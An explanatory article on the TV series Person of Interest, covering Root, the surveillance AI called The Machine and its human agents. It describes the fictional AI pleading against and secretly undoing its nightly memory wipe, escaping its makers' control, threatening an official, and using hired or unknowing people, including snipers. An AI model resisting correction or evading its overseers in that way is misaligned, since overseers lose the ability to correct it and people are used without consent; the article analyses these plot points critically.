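# Root and The Machine's human agents in Person of Interest

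## Who is Root, and why does she want to free The Machine?

*Person of Interest* is an American science fiction crime drama that aired on CBS for 103 episodes, from September 2011 to June 2016. It follows a small group of people in New York who act on tips from The Machine, a secret surveillance AI. The Machine turns out to be a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. Root, a hacker and contract killer played by Amy Acker, enters the story as the group's enemy. She believes The Machine is alive and wants to set it free.

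Jonathan Nolan created the series and ran it with Greg Plageman. The idea grew out of Nolan's work on the film *The Dark Knight*, according to Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan's 'Person of Interest' predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025). In that film, Batman hunts the Joker with a surveillance system that runs on cellphones, and Nolan realized that only neural networks could process so much data. He didn't have room to explore the idea in the film, so he made a series about it.

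Harold Finch (Michael Emerson), a reclusive billionaire programmer, built The Machine. In the pilot, transcribed in the Person of Interest Wiki's *Episode 1x01 "Pilot"*, he explains its origins to John Reese (Jim Caviezel), a former CIA operative he has just hired. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government gave itself the power to read every email and listen to every phone, and it needed a system that could pick out the terrorists. But The Machine detected all sorts of planned violence, so Finch taught it to keep two lists. Crimes that would kill on a large scale were "relevant" and went to the NSA or the FBI. Ordinary murders were "irrelevant", and The Machine erased them every midnight.

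Finch's business partner, Nathan Ingram, could not bear to ignore the people on the second list and began secretly saving them. When Finch found out, he cut off Ingram's feed, so nobody saw the next number, which was Ingram's. A government assassin then brought a captured bomber's van to the ferry terminal where Ingram planned to meet a reporter. The explosion killed Ingram and left Finch with a limp. Finch has worked the irrelevant numbers ever since. Besides Reese, he comes to rely on Lionel Fusco, a crooked detective whom Reese blackmails into helping, and Sameen Shaw, a government killer whose employers turned on her. The group, usually called Team Machine, later takes in Root as well.

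### What Finch locked away

Finch designed The Machine so that nobody, himself included, could get into it. SpoilerTV's *Person of Interest* (2012) recounts that in the second-season premiere he tells Root he was less worried about the officials he gave it to than about himself and people like the two of them. He feared what a clever person would do with control of it.

The Machine provides the Social Security number of someone involved in a coming crime, without indicating whether that person is the victim or the killer. Finch built himself a back door to receive these numbers, and he kept each message to nine digits because he would lose access if anyone discovered it.

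"Zero Day", the next-to-last episode of season 2, which aired on May 2, 2013, first reveals that Finch makes The Machine delete its own memories and identity every night. This is the harshest limit he places on it, and the pilot mentions only the deletion of the irrelevant list. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, The Machine deletes itself at midnight and comes back 1.618 seconds later with only its core code and the relevant numbers.

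Finch did this because The Machine had "imprinted" on him, like a child on a parent. Flashbacks in the season premiere show the early signs. In 2003 he tests The Machine by letting it coach him at blackjack, and the next day it keeps texting him to stay where he is. He thinks the texts are a bug, when they are meant to keep him from being hit by a car. He tells The Machine that it exists to protect everyone, not him in particular, but the attachment persists, and The Machine arranges for him to meet Grace Hendricks, the woman he later proposes to. This would understandably alarm him, because a system that watches everybody ought not to have a favorite.

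In a season 5 flashback set in 2006, Finch tells Ingram about a larger fear, that an artificial intelligence might come to see mankind as a threat. He settles on the nightly deletion as the answer. The Machine finds the code and pleads with him not to run it, but he runs it anyway. He then begs The Machine to speak, and it greets him and asks whether he is its administrator.

Some viewers found the erasure hard to believe. A commenter on Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest: Zero Day* (2013) asked how The Machine could tell a relevant threat from an irrelevant one with only a day's data. The show doesn't answer this very well. But the erasure is important to the drama because it gives Root, already a fanatic, a grievance.

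### From Bishop, Texas, to the kidnapping

Root's real name is Samantha Groves, and she grew up in Bishop, Texas. In 1991 she and her friend Hanna Frey, who was 14, were playing computer games in the town library. Hanna left first, and Samantha saw her get into the car of a local man, Trent Russell. Hanna never came back. Samantha told the librarian what she had seen, but the librarian was in love with Russell and called Samantha a liar. Two years later Samantha hacked into a drug lord's bank account, stole $100,000 and made Russell look like the thief, which got him killed. After her mother's death she left town and became a hacker and killer for hire under the name Root.

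Root first encounters Finch in the season 1 episode "Root Cause". A client has hired her to have a congressman murdered, and she has set up Scott Powell, an unemployed family man, to take the blame by planting evidence on his laptop. MetaFilter's *Person of Interest: Root Cause* (2024) recounts how an apparent weakness in the unknown hacker's firewall lures Finch into a trap, and within moments she is inside his system and he has to shut everything down. Finch and Reese save Powell, and Root kills her client and stages it as a suicide. She then opens a chat window on Finch's laptop, tells him he was a worthy opponent, and calls him Harold as she signs off.

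Root is curious about how two men beat her so efficiently, and by the season finale, "Firewall" (May 17, 2012), she knows enough about The Machine to use it as bait. Posing as a psychologist named Caroline Turing, she anonymously hires a ring of corrupt police to murder her. The Machine puts out Turing's number, and Reese comes to protect her. He cannot tell from the nine-digit number that she is both the target and the person who arranged the threat. Reese sends her to safety with Finch, but a former government official has reached Finch first and is holding him at gunpoint. Root shoots the official dead and takes Finch away.

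Root holds Finch captive for two episodes. She tells him that every system has a flaw and that his is caring about people, so she will kill a bystander if he tries to run. She drives him to a house in Maryland belonging to Denton Weeks, one of the officials who commissioned The Machine, where she interrogates Weeks about its location and then kills him. According to TV Fanatic's *Person of Interest Review* (2012), she is as eager throughout to prove a point to Finch about human nature as she is to find The Machine.

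TV Tropes' *Season 2, Episode 2* relates that Reese finds them because Finch left a cufflink beside a dead telephone after dialing a cipher for "train station" on it. At the station, Finch spoils Root's aim and she gets away. The trail to her had also led Reese and his police ally, Joss Carter, to Hanna Frey's body. Root phones Reese to thank him for that, an early hint that she doesn't regard everyone as disposable, and tells him she will be back for Finch.

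For months afterwards she hunts for The Machine's location. She takes a job as assistant to the Special Counsel, the official who coordinates the government's side of the project, and she tortures Shaw for the name of a man who helped house the hardware. By "Zero Day" she has taken Finch captive again, this time by threatening Grace. Together they break into a company that The Machine has secretly set up, where hired typists feed its deleted memories back to it. Root tells Finch "You killed it every night" after he explains that The Machine needs the typists because he designed it to delete its memories daily.

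### The case for freeing it

Most of her argument is already there in the premiere. She once realized, she tells Finch, that the stupid and selfish things people do are not their fault. Nobody designed us. We are an accident, "just bad code", by which she means faulty programs. The Machine is rational and beautiful by design. Finch replies that he made a system and nothing more. Root won't have it: to understand human behavior a thing must be at least as smart as a human, so he created a life, and then he "ripped out its voice, locked it in a cage" and gave it to corrupt people. With the discovery in "Zero Day", her case runs like this:

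1. People are badly made, because nobody made them on purpose.
2. The Machine understands people, which takes a mind at least equal to theirs, so it is alive.
3. Erasing a living mind's memory every night harms it, and in Root's view kills it.
4. Therefore Finch and the government should let it go.

Root's case for freeing The Machine barely depends on her claim that people are bad code. If The Machine is alive and the erasure kills it, Finch is doing something terrible however good or bad human beings are. The claim makes the people she hurts along the way matter less to her. It also fits poorly with her praise of design, since Finch, who designed The Machine, is human and so, in her view, bad code himself.

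The second step, from being smart to being alive, is too quick, because a program might predict people very well without having any experience of its own. The Machine's behavior is better evidence than anything in Root's speech. It grows attached to Finch and goes to extraordinary trouble to keep its memories. Gizmodo's *On Person of Interest, we confront the tragedy of AI life* read this as a survival instinct and conceded that Root "isn't quite as wrong as we thought before". Mark Oshiro, in *Mark Watches 'Person of Interest': S02E21*, likewise concluded that Finch had basically killed The Machine every day. The Doux Reviews reviewer was less sympathetic. She compared Root to activists who break into laboratories to free the monkeys, and thought freeing the monkeys made more sense, though she admitted she had caught herself writing "he" for The Machine.

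Whether the nightly wipe amounts to killing is harder to settle, because the core code survives and The Machine does the same job the next morning. But calling it amnesia is difficult to defend, since Finch meant the deletion to stop a self from forming, and the 2006 flashback shows The Machine asking him not to do it.

By "Zero Day," Finch has given some ground on whether The Machine is alive. He tells Root, "You call it a life. I call it a machine," and says the truth is somewhere in between. His stronger argument was always the danger of what he or Root might do with control of The Machine, and of what it might do out of devotion to one man. That doesn't answer Root's complaint, because The Machine could be dangerous and still be wronged, but her complaint doesn't address the danger either. Tiffany Vogt, who interviewed the producers for The TV Addict that May, identified the gap in Root's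 case by asking, "Free to do what?"

Nolan agreed with Root about what The Machine is. Gizmodo's *What makes the Machine on Person of Interest a science fiction rarity* reports that at Comic-Con in 2013 he called it a life that Finch had "turned back into a machine by preventing it from growing". He argued that growth is a defining part of life on Earth. He also thought The Machine was plainly benevolent, since it spends its time saving people. Viewers needn't accept his view just because he made the show, but it suggests that the show's makers wanted them to take Root's second step seriously.

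Before season 2, Nolan told TVLine's *Fall TV Preview* that, "like any great villain", Root would prove to have more in common with Finch than he believed. Plageman was more careful in the TV Addict interview, calling her a worthy adversary who could grasp the size of what Finch had made, and a villain "if you see her as such". He said Finch could understand her ideas even where he disagreed with them. When Vogt asked whether The Machine saw Root as friend or foe, Nolan said only that it was a really good question.

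Root insists on screen that she wants to free The Machine, not control it, and Vogt described her the same way. Acker agreed at Comic-Con, saying that Root thinks freeing it is "the greater good for everyone". TV Guide's *Amy Acker Puts Down Roots on Person of Interest* also recorded her saying there that Root isn't mean but gets upset when people don't do what she tells them, which suggests that Root's opposition to control has limits.

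### The empty vault

Root gets her chance when Decima Technologies, a private intelligence firm led by former British spy John Greer, attacks The Machine with a virus that forces it to reset. When The Machine restarts, it will call a payphone in the New York Public Library and give whoever answers full access for 24 hours. Root calls this "God mode" because The Machine guides the person moment by moment, where normally it would give only a number. Finch rewires the call so that it reaches two phones. Root answers one and Reese answers the other.

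MetaFilter's *Person of Interest: God Mode* (2024) recaps the season finale, also called "God Mode" (May 9, 2013), in which the characters race to reach The Machine's hardware. Root tracks down Lawrence Szilard, the last survivor of the team that installed The Machine, and hints at harm to his daughter to make him talk. He comes round to the idea of freeing it, but a government sniper shoots him. Root commandeers a private jet and takes Finch to a nuclear site in the Pacific Northwest. At the vault, she asks The Machine for the door code but gets no reply because her 24 hours are up. She forces an engineer to open it at gunpoint and goes in to meet what she calls "God".

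The room holds some leftover wires and a caretaker at a table. Finch tells Root that he has already set The Machine free. She doesn't believe him and is about to shoot him when Shaw, arriving with Reese, shoots her in the shoulder.

Finch was telling the truth. He had built The Machine to accept changes to its programming only while under attack, and had made sure that any attacker would start from code he wrote. Decima's virus contained a second one, which enabled The Machine to protect itself. The Machine then had itself shipped out, one node at a time, through a telephone call that the caretaker thought was from the Special Counsel. Finch says it now controls itself and will keep sending numbers if it wants to.

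So Finch, whom Root accused of murder, gives her what she asked for, but he shares only part of her reasoning. He had come to agree that he gave The Machine to the wrong people, but not that people are bad code. Finch also bears some blame for what happened to Reese. Reese's old employers had sent him to China after a laptop carrying Finch's code, and while he was gone the woman he loved was killed by her husband. Finch admits to Reese that he knew someone might get hurt.

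Finch won't leave Root for the government to kill, so he takes her along and has her committed to a psychiatric hospital. After several days without a number, a payphone rings near Finch and Reese, and the government gets a number too. Root is wandering the hospital corridor when another payphone rings. The Machine asks whether she can hear it, the same question it asked in the library, and she answers, "Absolutely." Finch had to rewire the library call, but The Machine placed this one itself.

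## How does The Machine act through people, and what is an "analog interface"?

Once it is free, The Machine can do a lot by itself. It makes phone calls, changes travel bookings and, by the end of the series, drives cars by remote control. In the hospital where Finch has left Root, it opens a drug dispenser for her. But it can't walk into a room or pick up a gun, and Root tells her psychiatrist, Ronald Carmichael, that it needs her because of limits like these, according to the Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine*. Most people who work for it never talk to it, and many don't know it exists.

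### Numbers, paychecks and directions

At minimum, The Machine gives people a Social Security number. For relevant threats, it inserts the number into an FBI or NSA report without identifying the source. Some agents who act on these reports know the source only as "Research". Finch gets the irrelevant numbers by payphone, in a code made of book titles and authors' initials. He looks up the books in the library catalog and combines their Dewey Decimal numbers into a Social Security number.

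The Machine gives people only a number, so they have to work out what the problem is, and sometimes they get it wrong. In the season 3 episode "4C", The Machine flags Owen Matthews because an assassin plans to crash the airliner he is on. The government's own killers assume the problem is that Matthews might testify and embarrass them, so they try to murder him too. Reese has quit the team and is leaving the country. The Machine changes his itinerary to put him on Matthews's plane, and Reese at first blames Finch.

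The Machine also hires people. The typists Root and Finch found in "Zero Day" worked for a company that also bought payphone firms. Its chief executive was Ernest Thornhill, a man The Machine had invented. Gizmodo's *The Machine speaks on Person of Interest* recalls that the typists did not know who their absent boss really was. A second company, Thornhill Utilities, later housed The Machine. Its staff attach boxes to the power grid, and The Machine's signals travel through spare capacity in the copper wires. The staff are forbidden to look inside the boxes, and one employee disappeared after doing so.

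We don't see the typists come to any harm, but they didn't know they were helping an AI remember, so they could neither agree nor refuse. The Machine can use the same arrangement for much worse jobs. In the series finale it hires snipers, who kill three corrupt policemen to save Reese and Fusco.

In god mode, The Machine is in much closer contact with its agent. When Root and Reese first had it, The Machine gave them directions by the clock face, such as "3 o'clock". Reese gets it again at the end of season 4, when The Machine faxes him instructions for escaping from a gang and then guides him through his earpiece. He fills the place with smoke and shoots men he cannot see, because The Machine tells him where they are. The Person of Interest Wiki seems to overstate god mode when it describes it as full access to The Machine's data. Root spent her first 24 hours in god mode hunting for the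 hardware, and The Machine could presumably have told her where it was.

### The patient at Stoneridge

At the hospital, Root's contact with The Machine is no longer limited to a day. The show often presents scenes through The Machine's cameras, with a colored box around each face that shows how The Machine classifies that person. Root gets a new kind of box, black with yellow corners, and the label "analog interface". In computing, an interface is the part of a system that outsiders deal with, and "analog" marks Root as the part that isn't digital. She speaks to people for The Machine and does physical tasks that it can't.

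The Machine considers the possible outcomes of its involvement with Root before choosing her. The Person of Interest Wiki describes a readout of these calculations from the season 3 premiere. The Machine puts the chance of activating her as its interface at 28 percent, a course that carries a significant risk of her capture or death. It rates global thermonuclear war as more likely than Root having a child, and it has no figure for the odds of successfully "retasking" her.

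Carmichael thinks Root is hearing voices and bars her from using the telephone. She recites his secrets to him, down to the nine cigarettes a week he smokes in the parking lot. Later, when he points out that the phone she has been talking on isn't connected to any network, she tells him that "God doesn't need AT&T". Hersh, a government assassin, comes to the hospital to kill her. At her request, The Machine releases an anesthetic through the air conditioning, and she walks out past the unconscious guards, taking a gun from one of them. Following The Machine's directions, she shoots Hersh. She considers killing him, but The Machine tells her not to. He survives, and a few months later he shoots and captures her.

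Root's first job after the escape is to abduct Shaw, whom she needs as a partner. She explains that The Machine now has a category of numbers that are neither relevant nor irrelevant. Root handles this category, which The Machine labels "tertiary operations" on screen. She gets the CIA to lock her in a secret prison so that she can free another prisoner, Jason Greenfield, a hacker who has deserted Vigilance, a violent anti-surveillance group. She gives him money and a new identity in South America and says she is only following orders.

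Shaw knocks Root out as soon as the job is done, and Finch locks her in his library, inside a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. Root warns him that The Machine will be angry. Finch asks whether she has considered that The Machine might want her there. She hasn't, and it's a good question, because until then she has taken whatever suits her mission as The Machine's will. Some weeks later Finch lets her out to help find Reese. She could run afterwards, but she goes back to her cell.

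### Torture and a message in "Aletheia"

The Machine first speaks through Root at length in "Aletheia", which aired on January 7, 2014. Control (Camryn Manheim), the official who runs the government's side of the project, wants access to The Machine and is holding Finch, Shaw and Arthur Claypool. Claypool, an old friend of Finch's, built Samaritan, a rival AI that the government shut down in 2005. Root bursts in and frees the captives, but Hersh captures her.

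Control repeatedly injects Root with a tranquilizer and then an amphetamine, a method that would eventually make her heart give out. Root finally admits that she is the interface. To cut the connection, Control surgically removes a small bone from Root's right ear without anesthesia, which leaves her deaf on that side.

But Control has also put a phone on the table, and it has been sending Root Morse code at a pitch that people of Control's age can no longer hear. MetaFilter's *Person of Interest: Aletheia* (2025) includes a transcription. The message begins with "sorry" and lists sweating, a raised heart rate and quick breathing as signs of fear. It then gives a position, "2 o'clock", and describes a torn knee ligament that surgery only partly repaired, evidently so that Root will know where to kick a guard. Root has also picked Control's pocket and taken her knife, and she soon has Control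 in the chair.

Root now speaks as The Machine. Control insists that The Machine belongs to her, and it answers that she belongs to it. It says it guards both her and something she loves at an address in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which she had thought nobody knew about. "Do not question my judgements, do not pursue me or my agents," Root tells her. When Control asks what it wants, it replies, "To save you." She asks from what, and Root giggles and says, "Isn't she the best?"

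The Gizmodo reviewer wasn't sure how much of this came from The Machine and how much was Root's "weird interpretation". Root can't have invented the address, and the giggle is surely her own, but there is no way to tell where the rest came from, because she is the only person in the room who can hear The Machine. Any AI that speaks through a person has this problem, and it would remain even if Root were scrupulously honest.

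### An implant and pieces of a puzzle

Gizmodo's *The Machine is on the warpath, on Person of Interest* describes how the partnership works by March 2014, in the episode "/", named after the symbol for a computer's root directory. Root listens to directions through an earbud, grabs carefully chosen people, uses them for a task and then does them a favor. For example, she takes a car thief out of a prison van and passes him off as a Defense Department employee so that he can collect a classified message.

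She also begins to gather her own team. She sends Daniel Casey, a hacker whom Reese once spared against orders, to find Greenfield. Her third recruit is Daizo, a Japanese forger she saved from the police.

Decima jams the signal to Root's earbud and seizes Cyrus Wells, a janitor she is protecting. Root then gets Finch to redesign part of a cochlear implant, a device that restores hearing, and blackmails a doctor into fitting it in the ear that Control's surgery damaged. The surgery has thus led to a permanent connection with The Machine that nobody can jam. *I AM the Interface*, Michelle Parke's conference talk on the series, treats the implant as one way for a human being to become a cyborg. Acker said that Root was "directly implanted with the Machine", but that is an overstatement, since the device is a receiver and The Machine itself is located in the power grid.

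In Gizmodo's *Amy Acker Tells Us About The Evolution Of Root*, Acker said that Root isn't a puppet and that The Machine treats her the way it has always treated Finch. She said it "doesn't give all the information" but gives Root pieces of puzzles, and knows which ones she likes to figure out. Acker also compared the arrangement to "having access to Google in my brain". The comparison doesn't really fit, because a search engine responds to whatever its user types, while The Machine chooses what Root gets to know.

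The episodes support the puzzle version. The Machine gives Wells's number to Root and Finch at the same moment, apparently without warning either about the other, and Finch concludes that Root is the danger. In "Beta", a payphone rings while Root is helping Reese and Shaw evade Decima, and she tells them there is no time for irrelevant numbers. She is shocked when The Machine then tells her the number belongs to Grace Hendricks, the woman Finch wanted to marry. Executive producer Greg Plageman told TVLine in *Person Of Interest EPs Talk '/' Episode, Wild Road Trip* (2014) that Root has a direct line to The Machine, but she learns about Grace hardly sooner than Reese does.

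Some of the gaps are things The Machine doesn't know. In the next episode, Root says that The Machine has detected other threats but lacks information, and that the team must be its eyes and ears. It must be hard for her to tell whether The Machine is withholding something or doesn't know it.

The purpose of Root's recruits becomes clear only at the end of season 3, when Decima has stolen Samaritan's code and is about to bring the system online. Casey, Greenfield and Daizo help Root alter seven of Samaritan's servers so that it will ignore seven people living under new identities: Finch, Reese, Shaw, Root and the three hackers themselves. The hackers offer to go with her to plant the servers, but she gives them their new papers and sends them away because The Machine has calculated that they would all die if they went together. Afterwards she tells Finch that her work was always about survival,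 not winning.

Constant conversation becomes too risky with Samaritan watching, so The Machine speaks to Root far less, though she still has the implant. In "Prophets" she admits to Finch that she is afraid without its guidance. The Machine gives her a new cover identity, and the job that goes with it, every couple of days. Acker said in Gizmodo's *How Did This Turn Into A Flirty Thing?* that Root now has to make her own decisions without the information she used to get.

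Unlike a payphone, the implant also exposes Root to physical harm when The Machine makes a mistake. In season 5, Finch rebuilds The Machine after Samaritan has nearly destroyed it, and it restarts with no sense of time. It mistakes Root's old murders for current events, classes her as a threat, and overloads the implant to hurt her.

### Samaritan's interface

Samaritan also has a human interface. In "The Cold War" (December 16, 2014), it tries to draw The Machine into the open by stopping crime in New York for a day, then letting it go unchecked. The Machine agrees to talk and sends Root to a school in New Rochelle, where a small boy, Gabriel Hayward (Oakes Fegley), speaks for Samaritan. The AIs argue through Root and Gabriel about whether people need freedom or firm direction. Samaritan promises to destroy The Machine and asks whether The Machine intends to let its agents die as well.

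Acker told TV Guide that she sensed in Root "a hesitation or maybe a fear" about this meeting. Seeing Gabriel probably made it worse, because he does the same job for Samaritan that she does for The Machine. Root is an adult who spent a year looking for The Machine and would be heartbroken to lose the job, whereas a child can't agree to such work in any serious sense. Samaritan keeps using Gabriel, who turns up at the White House two episodes later to demand a meeting with the president.

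### Simulations and chess

"If-Then-Else" (January 6, 2015) shows what happens before an instruction reaches Root. Samaritan has crashed the stock market, and Finch, Root, Reese and Fusco are in the basement of the New York Stock Exchange to install software that will stop the collapse. Samaritan's operatives have pinned them down in a break room. Shaw is on a subway train with a man who has the access codes they need, and another passenger, Gary, is wearing a bomb. Root asks The Machine for help, and most of the episode takes place in the few seconds before it answers.

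The Machine simulates a course of action, discards it if it goes badly and starts again from the present. In the first run that viewers see, Finch and Root head for the servers while Reese and Fusco deal with the elevator. Shaw shoots Gary before she has the codes, and Finch dies. The second run swaps the pairs, and Reese and Root die. In the third, all four stay together and Shaw talks Gary out of setting off the bomb. Time is short, so The Machine sends Root this plan, although it gives the team only a 2.07 percent chance of surviving. The estimate rises to 22.48 percent when Shaw arrives to help.

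The Person of Interest Wiki gives the on-screen labels of these runs as options 336,742, 506,738 and 833,333, but the episode doesn't give a total number of runs. To save time, The Machine abbreviates the dialogue in the third run, so Reese says "Coolly delivered sadistic warning" and Root says "Funny yet insightful retort". The joke also suggests how thoroughly The Machine understands the people it depends on.

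Between the runs, flashbacks to 2003 show Finch teaching The Machine chess in a park. It opens badly, learns to sacrifice its queen and eventually beats him. Finch then says he doesn't enjoy the game. TV Obsessive quotes him as saying that chess came from a brutal age when everyone believed some people were worth more than others. "Real people aren't pieces," he tells The Machine, and anyone who looks at the world that way "deserves to lose".

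The A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest: "If-Then-Else"* (2015) says The Machine follows Finch's lesson, and points out that even the bomber's life counts. But it also says The Machine lets the team risk their lives because the many outweigh the few, which is close to what Finch warned against. The Machine rejects the plans in which team members die, but it has no safe plan, so the team has to take a 2 percent chance that looks very much like a gambit to them.

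Then the elevator fails, and somebody has to press an override button across the room. Shaw kisses Root, pushes her back inside and goes to press it. Martine Rousseau, a Samaritan operative, shoots Shaw as the doors close. Finch forbade The Machine to sacrifice people, but his rule doesn't cover a person who decides to sacrifice herself.

Root sees none of The Machine's reasoning. TV Obsessive points out that the other human characters don't either, and that they keep doubting The Machine because they can't see what the episode shows the audience. Two episodes later, The Machine orders Root and Reese, in code, to stop looking for Shaw, who is alive and held by Samaritan.

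### One of many relationships

Just after "Aletheia" aired, Jonathan Nolan told Gizmodo in *Person of Interest's producers tell us what the Machine really is* that much science fiction gives an AI a single voice and a single plan, but that he pictured The Machine as something more like the CIA. In 1959, he said, one group there was working toward killing Fidel Castro while another down the hallway was courting his friendship. The Machine can likewise be "authentically itself while also entertaining different relationships with everyone". Its relationship with Root differs from its relationship with Finch, which keeps to the terms he wanted. Nolan added that having many versions of The Machine doesn't invalidate what Root says to Control.

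"Aletheia" fits this description. The Machine threatens Control, and the next day it plays Claypool old footage of his late wife as he lies in a hospital bed losing his memory.

Root tells Carmichael that a god has chosen her. If Nolan is right, The Machine's attention to her is real and she hears more from it than anyone else does, but that doesn't make her version of it the true one. The terse phone calls Finch gets are just as much The Machine as the voice in her ear. She almost sees this when she is locked in the library and tells Finch not to be jealous, because "Mom still loves us both". The CIA comparison also gives some cause for worry, since Root can't vouch for everything The Machine is doing elsewhere, just as Castro's would-be friends in the agency could not have vouched for their colleagues.

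The Machine has other agents besides Root. It labels Reese its "primary asset", and it gave him new numbers when Root first kidnapped Finch. In "Synecdoche", after Root's death late in season 5, Reese, Shaw and Fusco are trying to stop an assassination of the president when they run into a second team. Its members, Joey Durban, Logan Pierce and Harper Rose, were all numbers in earlier seasons. Harper remarks that it's myopic to think murder happens only in New York. The show never explains how this team gets its numbers.

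The Machine passes Root's rotating identities on to Shaw. Shaw has none of Root's reverence for it, and she once threatened Root with a knife to get out of working for it. By the last scene of the series, Reese is dead and Finch is in Italy. The Machine needs someone in New York, so it calls Shaw on a payphone.

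## Does the show treat Root's faith as wise or dangerous?

Root worships The Machine, whereas Shaw can work for it without revering it. On the whole the show rewards Root's faith, since The Machine turns out to be kind and serving it makes her a better person. But John Greer, the head of Decima, has the same devotion to Samaritan, a tyrannical AI, and dies for it. Root's faith is well placed but not especially wise, because little in it would have helped her recognize the wrong AI if she had found that one first.

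Root tells Carmichael at the hospital that her god came into being in Manhattan eleven years earlier and hasn't yet told her why it chose her. She admits she is scared of what will happen. Later, in the season 3 episode "/", she tells Finch that the universe is "infinite and chaotic and cold" and that it never had a plan until now. Her god is younger than she is, and she knows the man who built it. The Machine can't explain why Hanna Frey died, only bring some order to what happens next, and Root is ready to die for that. At the end of season 3 she sets out to enter Samaritan's facility alone, and Shaw has to come after her.

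The show's makers also use religious language about Root. In a May 2016 TV Insider interview, *‘Person of Interest’ Bosses on Finch’s New Mindset, Root’s Evolution*, Greg Plageman called her The Machine's "primary acolyte" and "its biggest cheerleader". Jonathan Nolan said that Finch built The Machine to solve a problem, while Root had been looking for the solace of such an entity since childhood. He said that she wanted "something beyond good and evil" and that she has more faith in The Machine than any other character.

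If that is what she wanted, she must have been disappointed, because The Machine starts by teaching her not to kill. At the hospital she tells Carmichael that he has been overhearing her argue with The Machine about whether she will murder him. Carmichael lives, and so does Hersh, the assassin The Machine tells her to spare. Months later Hersh helps Reese look for the courthouse where Vigilance has put Finch on trial, and he dies trying to disarm a bomb there.

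The Machine may have restrained Root to protect Finch, its maker, as well as to reform her. According to the Person of Interest Wiki's *Root*, the Machine calculated a 12 percent chance that a murder she was threatening to commit would set off events that killed Finch.

### Cyrus Wells

The episode "/" (March 18, 2014) gives the fullest account of how Root changes. The Machine sends her to New York to find Cyrus Wells, a janitor. She doesn't know why, and The A.V. Club observed that she likes it that way. Wells doesn't mind not knowing either. He believes everything follows a plan and that Root is part of it. Finch has also received Wells's number, and when he asks Root what she knows about Wells, she says he is just a janitor.

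Then she sees a photograph in Wells's apartment of him with two friends, and later he tells her about them. The three had met in college and founded an investment firm, which made millions during the financial crash. In April 2009 a gunman opened fire in their office, killing both friends and wounding Wells and four others. Wells spent ten weeks in intensive care and never went back to finance. Root already knows about the shooting because she sent the gunman, hired by an executive who was losing money in the crash.

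Decima's men seize Wells because his eye will get them past a retinal scanner. He cleans a floor where an NSA front company keeps a processor fast enough to run Samaritan. Root goes to Finch for help with her implant, and he asks why she isn't trying to rescue Wells. Close to tears, she admits that The Machine keeps telling her to save him, and she asks Finch how badly he had to break it "to make it care about people so much". Finch replies, "That's what made it work."

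Inside the building, Root has to choose between protecting the processor and rescuing Wells. She chooses Wells and, according to Gizmodo, takes some bullets for him, while Decima gets away with the processor. Wells thanks her and leaves without learning what she did to his friends.

That autumn, Acker told Gizmodo that Root would never have made this choice before. The choice is good evidence that trusting The Machine has improved her, but it was also obedience, because The Machine had been telling her to save Wells. Her guilt is more convincing, because The Machine can't order her to feel sorry. Her silence afterwards suggests that she still has room to improve.

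The reviewer at Mark Watches concluded that The Machine was the real moral agent in the episode. It put Root in the path of Wells, whose life she had changed, and it may have wanted to protect the chip, save him and teach her something. That would be a rather manipulative way to teach, though Wells was in danger anyway because Decima needed his eye.

TV Obsessive wished the writers had done more with the conflict between Root's devotion and her disregard for human life, since she mostly just returns "a bit less murder-y" each time. But the change lasts. At the start of season 4, Root persuades a despairing Finch to care about the numbers again. Acker told TVLine that this showed Root had been listening to Finch and had learned what The Machine was trying to teach her. The Machine later credits the change to her meeting Finch.

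### The congressman

Four weeks after "/", in "Death Benefit", The Machine seems to want something very different. It gives Finch the number of Roger McCourt, a congressman who chairs the House Rules Committee, which controls the flow of legislation. McCourt is an outspoken critic of government surveillance, so Finch and Reese suppose somebody wants to silence him. Reese fires a few shots near him so that he gets Secret Service protection, then steals an agent's identity and joins the detail.

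The team has misunderstood the threat. When they capture a Decima operative, Finch searches his phone and finds orders to protect McCourt. The congressman has been taking stock tips from Decima and, in return, is rushing through the legislation Samaritan needs. Reese realizes that McCourt is indeed the victim, and that the threat to him is "Us".

Finch tries to talk McCourt out of the deal, threatens to report him and offers him money. None of it works. People want protection, McCourt says, they "just don't want to know how", which is what Finch himself told Reese in the pilot. That leaves the three of them arguing in a stranger's house about whether to kill him:

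- Reese points out that the government has been killing people whose numbers The Machine supplied for years. One death now would save many, and he reminds Finch that failing to act had already cost them Joss Carter.
- Shaw says she would have shot McCourt six months ago. She has got used to saving people since then, but they did that by trusting The Machine, and she thinks they should still trust it.
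- Finch says that they protect people and are not assassins. If The Machine is asking them to commit murder, "that's a place I can't go".

Shaw's argument is Root's position without the religion. Reese draws his gun and goes in to Congressman McCourt, but when the police storm the house a few minutes later, they find McCourt alive. Reese had time to shoot, so he probably decided to spare him, as the Person of Interest Wiki's *Death Benefit* says. The A.V. Club thought instead that the raid ended the debate before anyone had settled it.

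The Machine gave the team only McCourt's number, so it may not have been asking them to kill him. The A.V. Club's reviewer wondered whether it had detected that Reese and his friends were a threat to McCourt, but they had no reason to go near him until his number came up. More oddly, Root seems to have passed on no order to kill anyone, though she was in touch with The Machine throughout and phoned Shaw to send her to the rescue. Still, Root later talks as though killing McCourt had been the point, and she is the person most likely to know.

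PopOptiq's *Person of Interest Season 3 Episode 20 Death Benefit* argues that The Machine thinks much as a human would but has no conscience to stop it. The Machine's behavior doesn't quite fit that description. It can hire snipers, as it does in the series finale, so it didn't need to bring the episode's problem to Finch, the person most likely to refuse.

The refusal has bad consequences. McCourt promises to get the legislation through, and the government lets Greer test Samaritan on New York's surveillance feeds for 24 hours. Greer uses the feeds to look for Finch. In the season finale, "Deus Ex Machina" (May 13, 2014), Samaritan comes fully online. Root tells Finch that they lost any chance of stopping it "when we didn't kill the congressman". Doux Reviews noted that dozens of innocent people had died because the team didn't act, and said the show was right to let the audience decide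 whether the team should have.

The story supports The Machine's forecast much more than it justifies murder. Samaritan is as dangerous as Reese feared, but nobody ever shows that killing McCourt would have stopped it. Greer had plenty of money and could have bought another politician. Root's statement is weak evidence because she is presumably repeating The Machine's own estimate, and the dispute is about whether to trust The Machine. Finch never said that sparing McCourt would do little harm. Nolan told TV Insider in 2016 that the writers weren't saying Finch's philosophy had been wrong all those years; "it's just that it's challenged".

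The Wiki compares the dilemma to the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will kill five people unless you switch it to a track where it will kill one. The comparison makes killing McCourt look better than it was, because someone at the switch can see the five people, while Finch's team had a nine-digit number and Reese's guess about what it meant.

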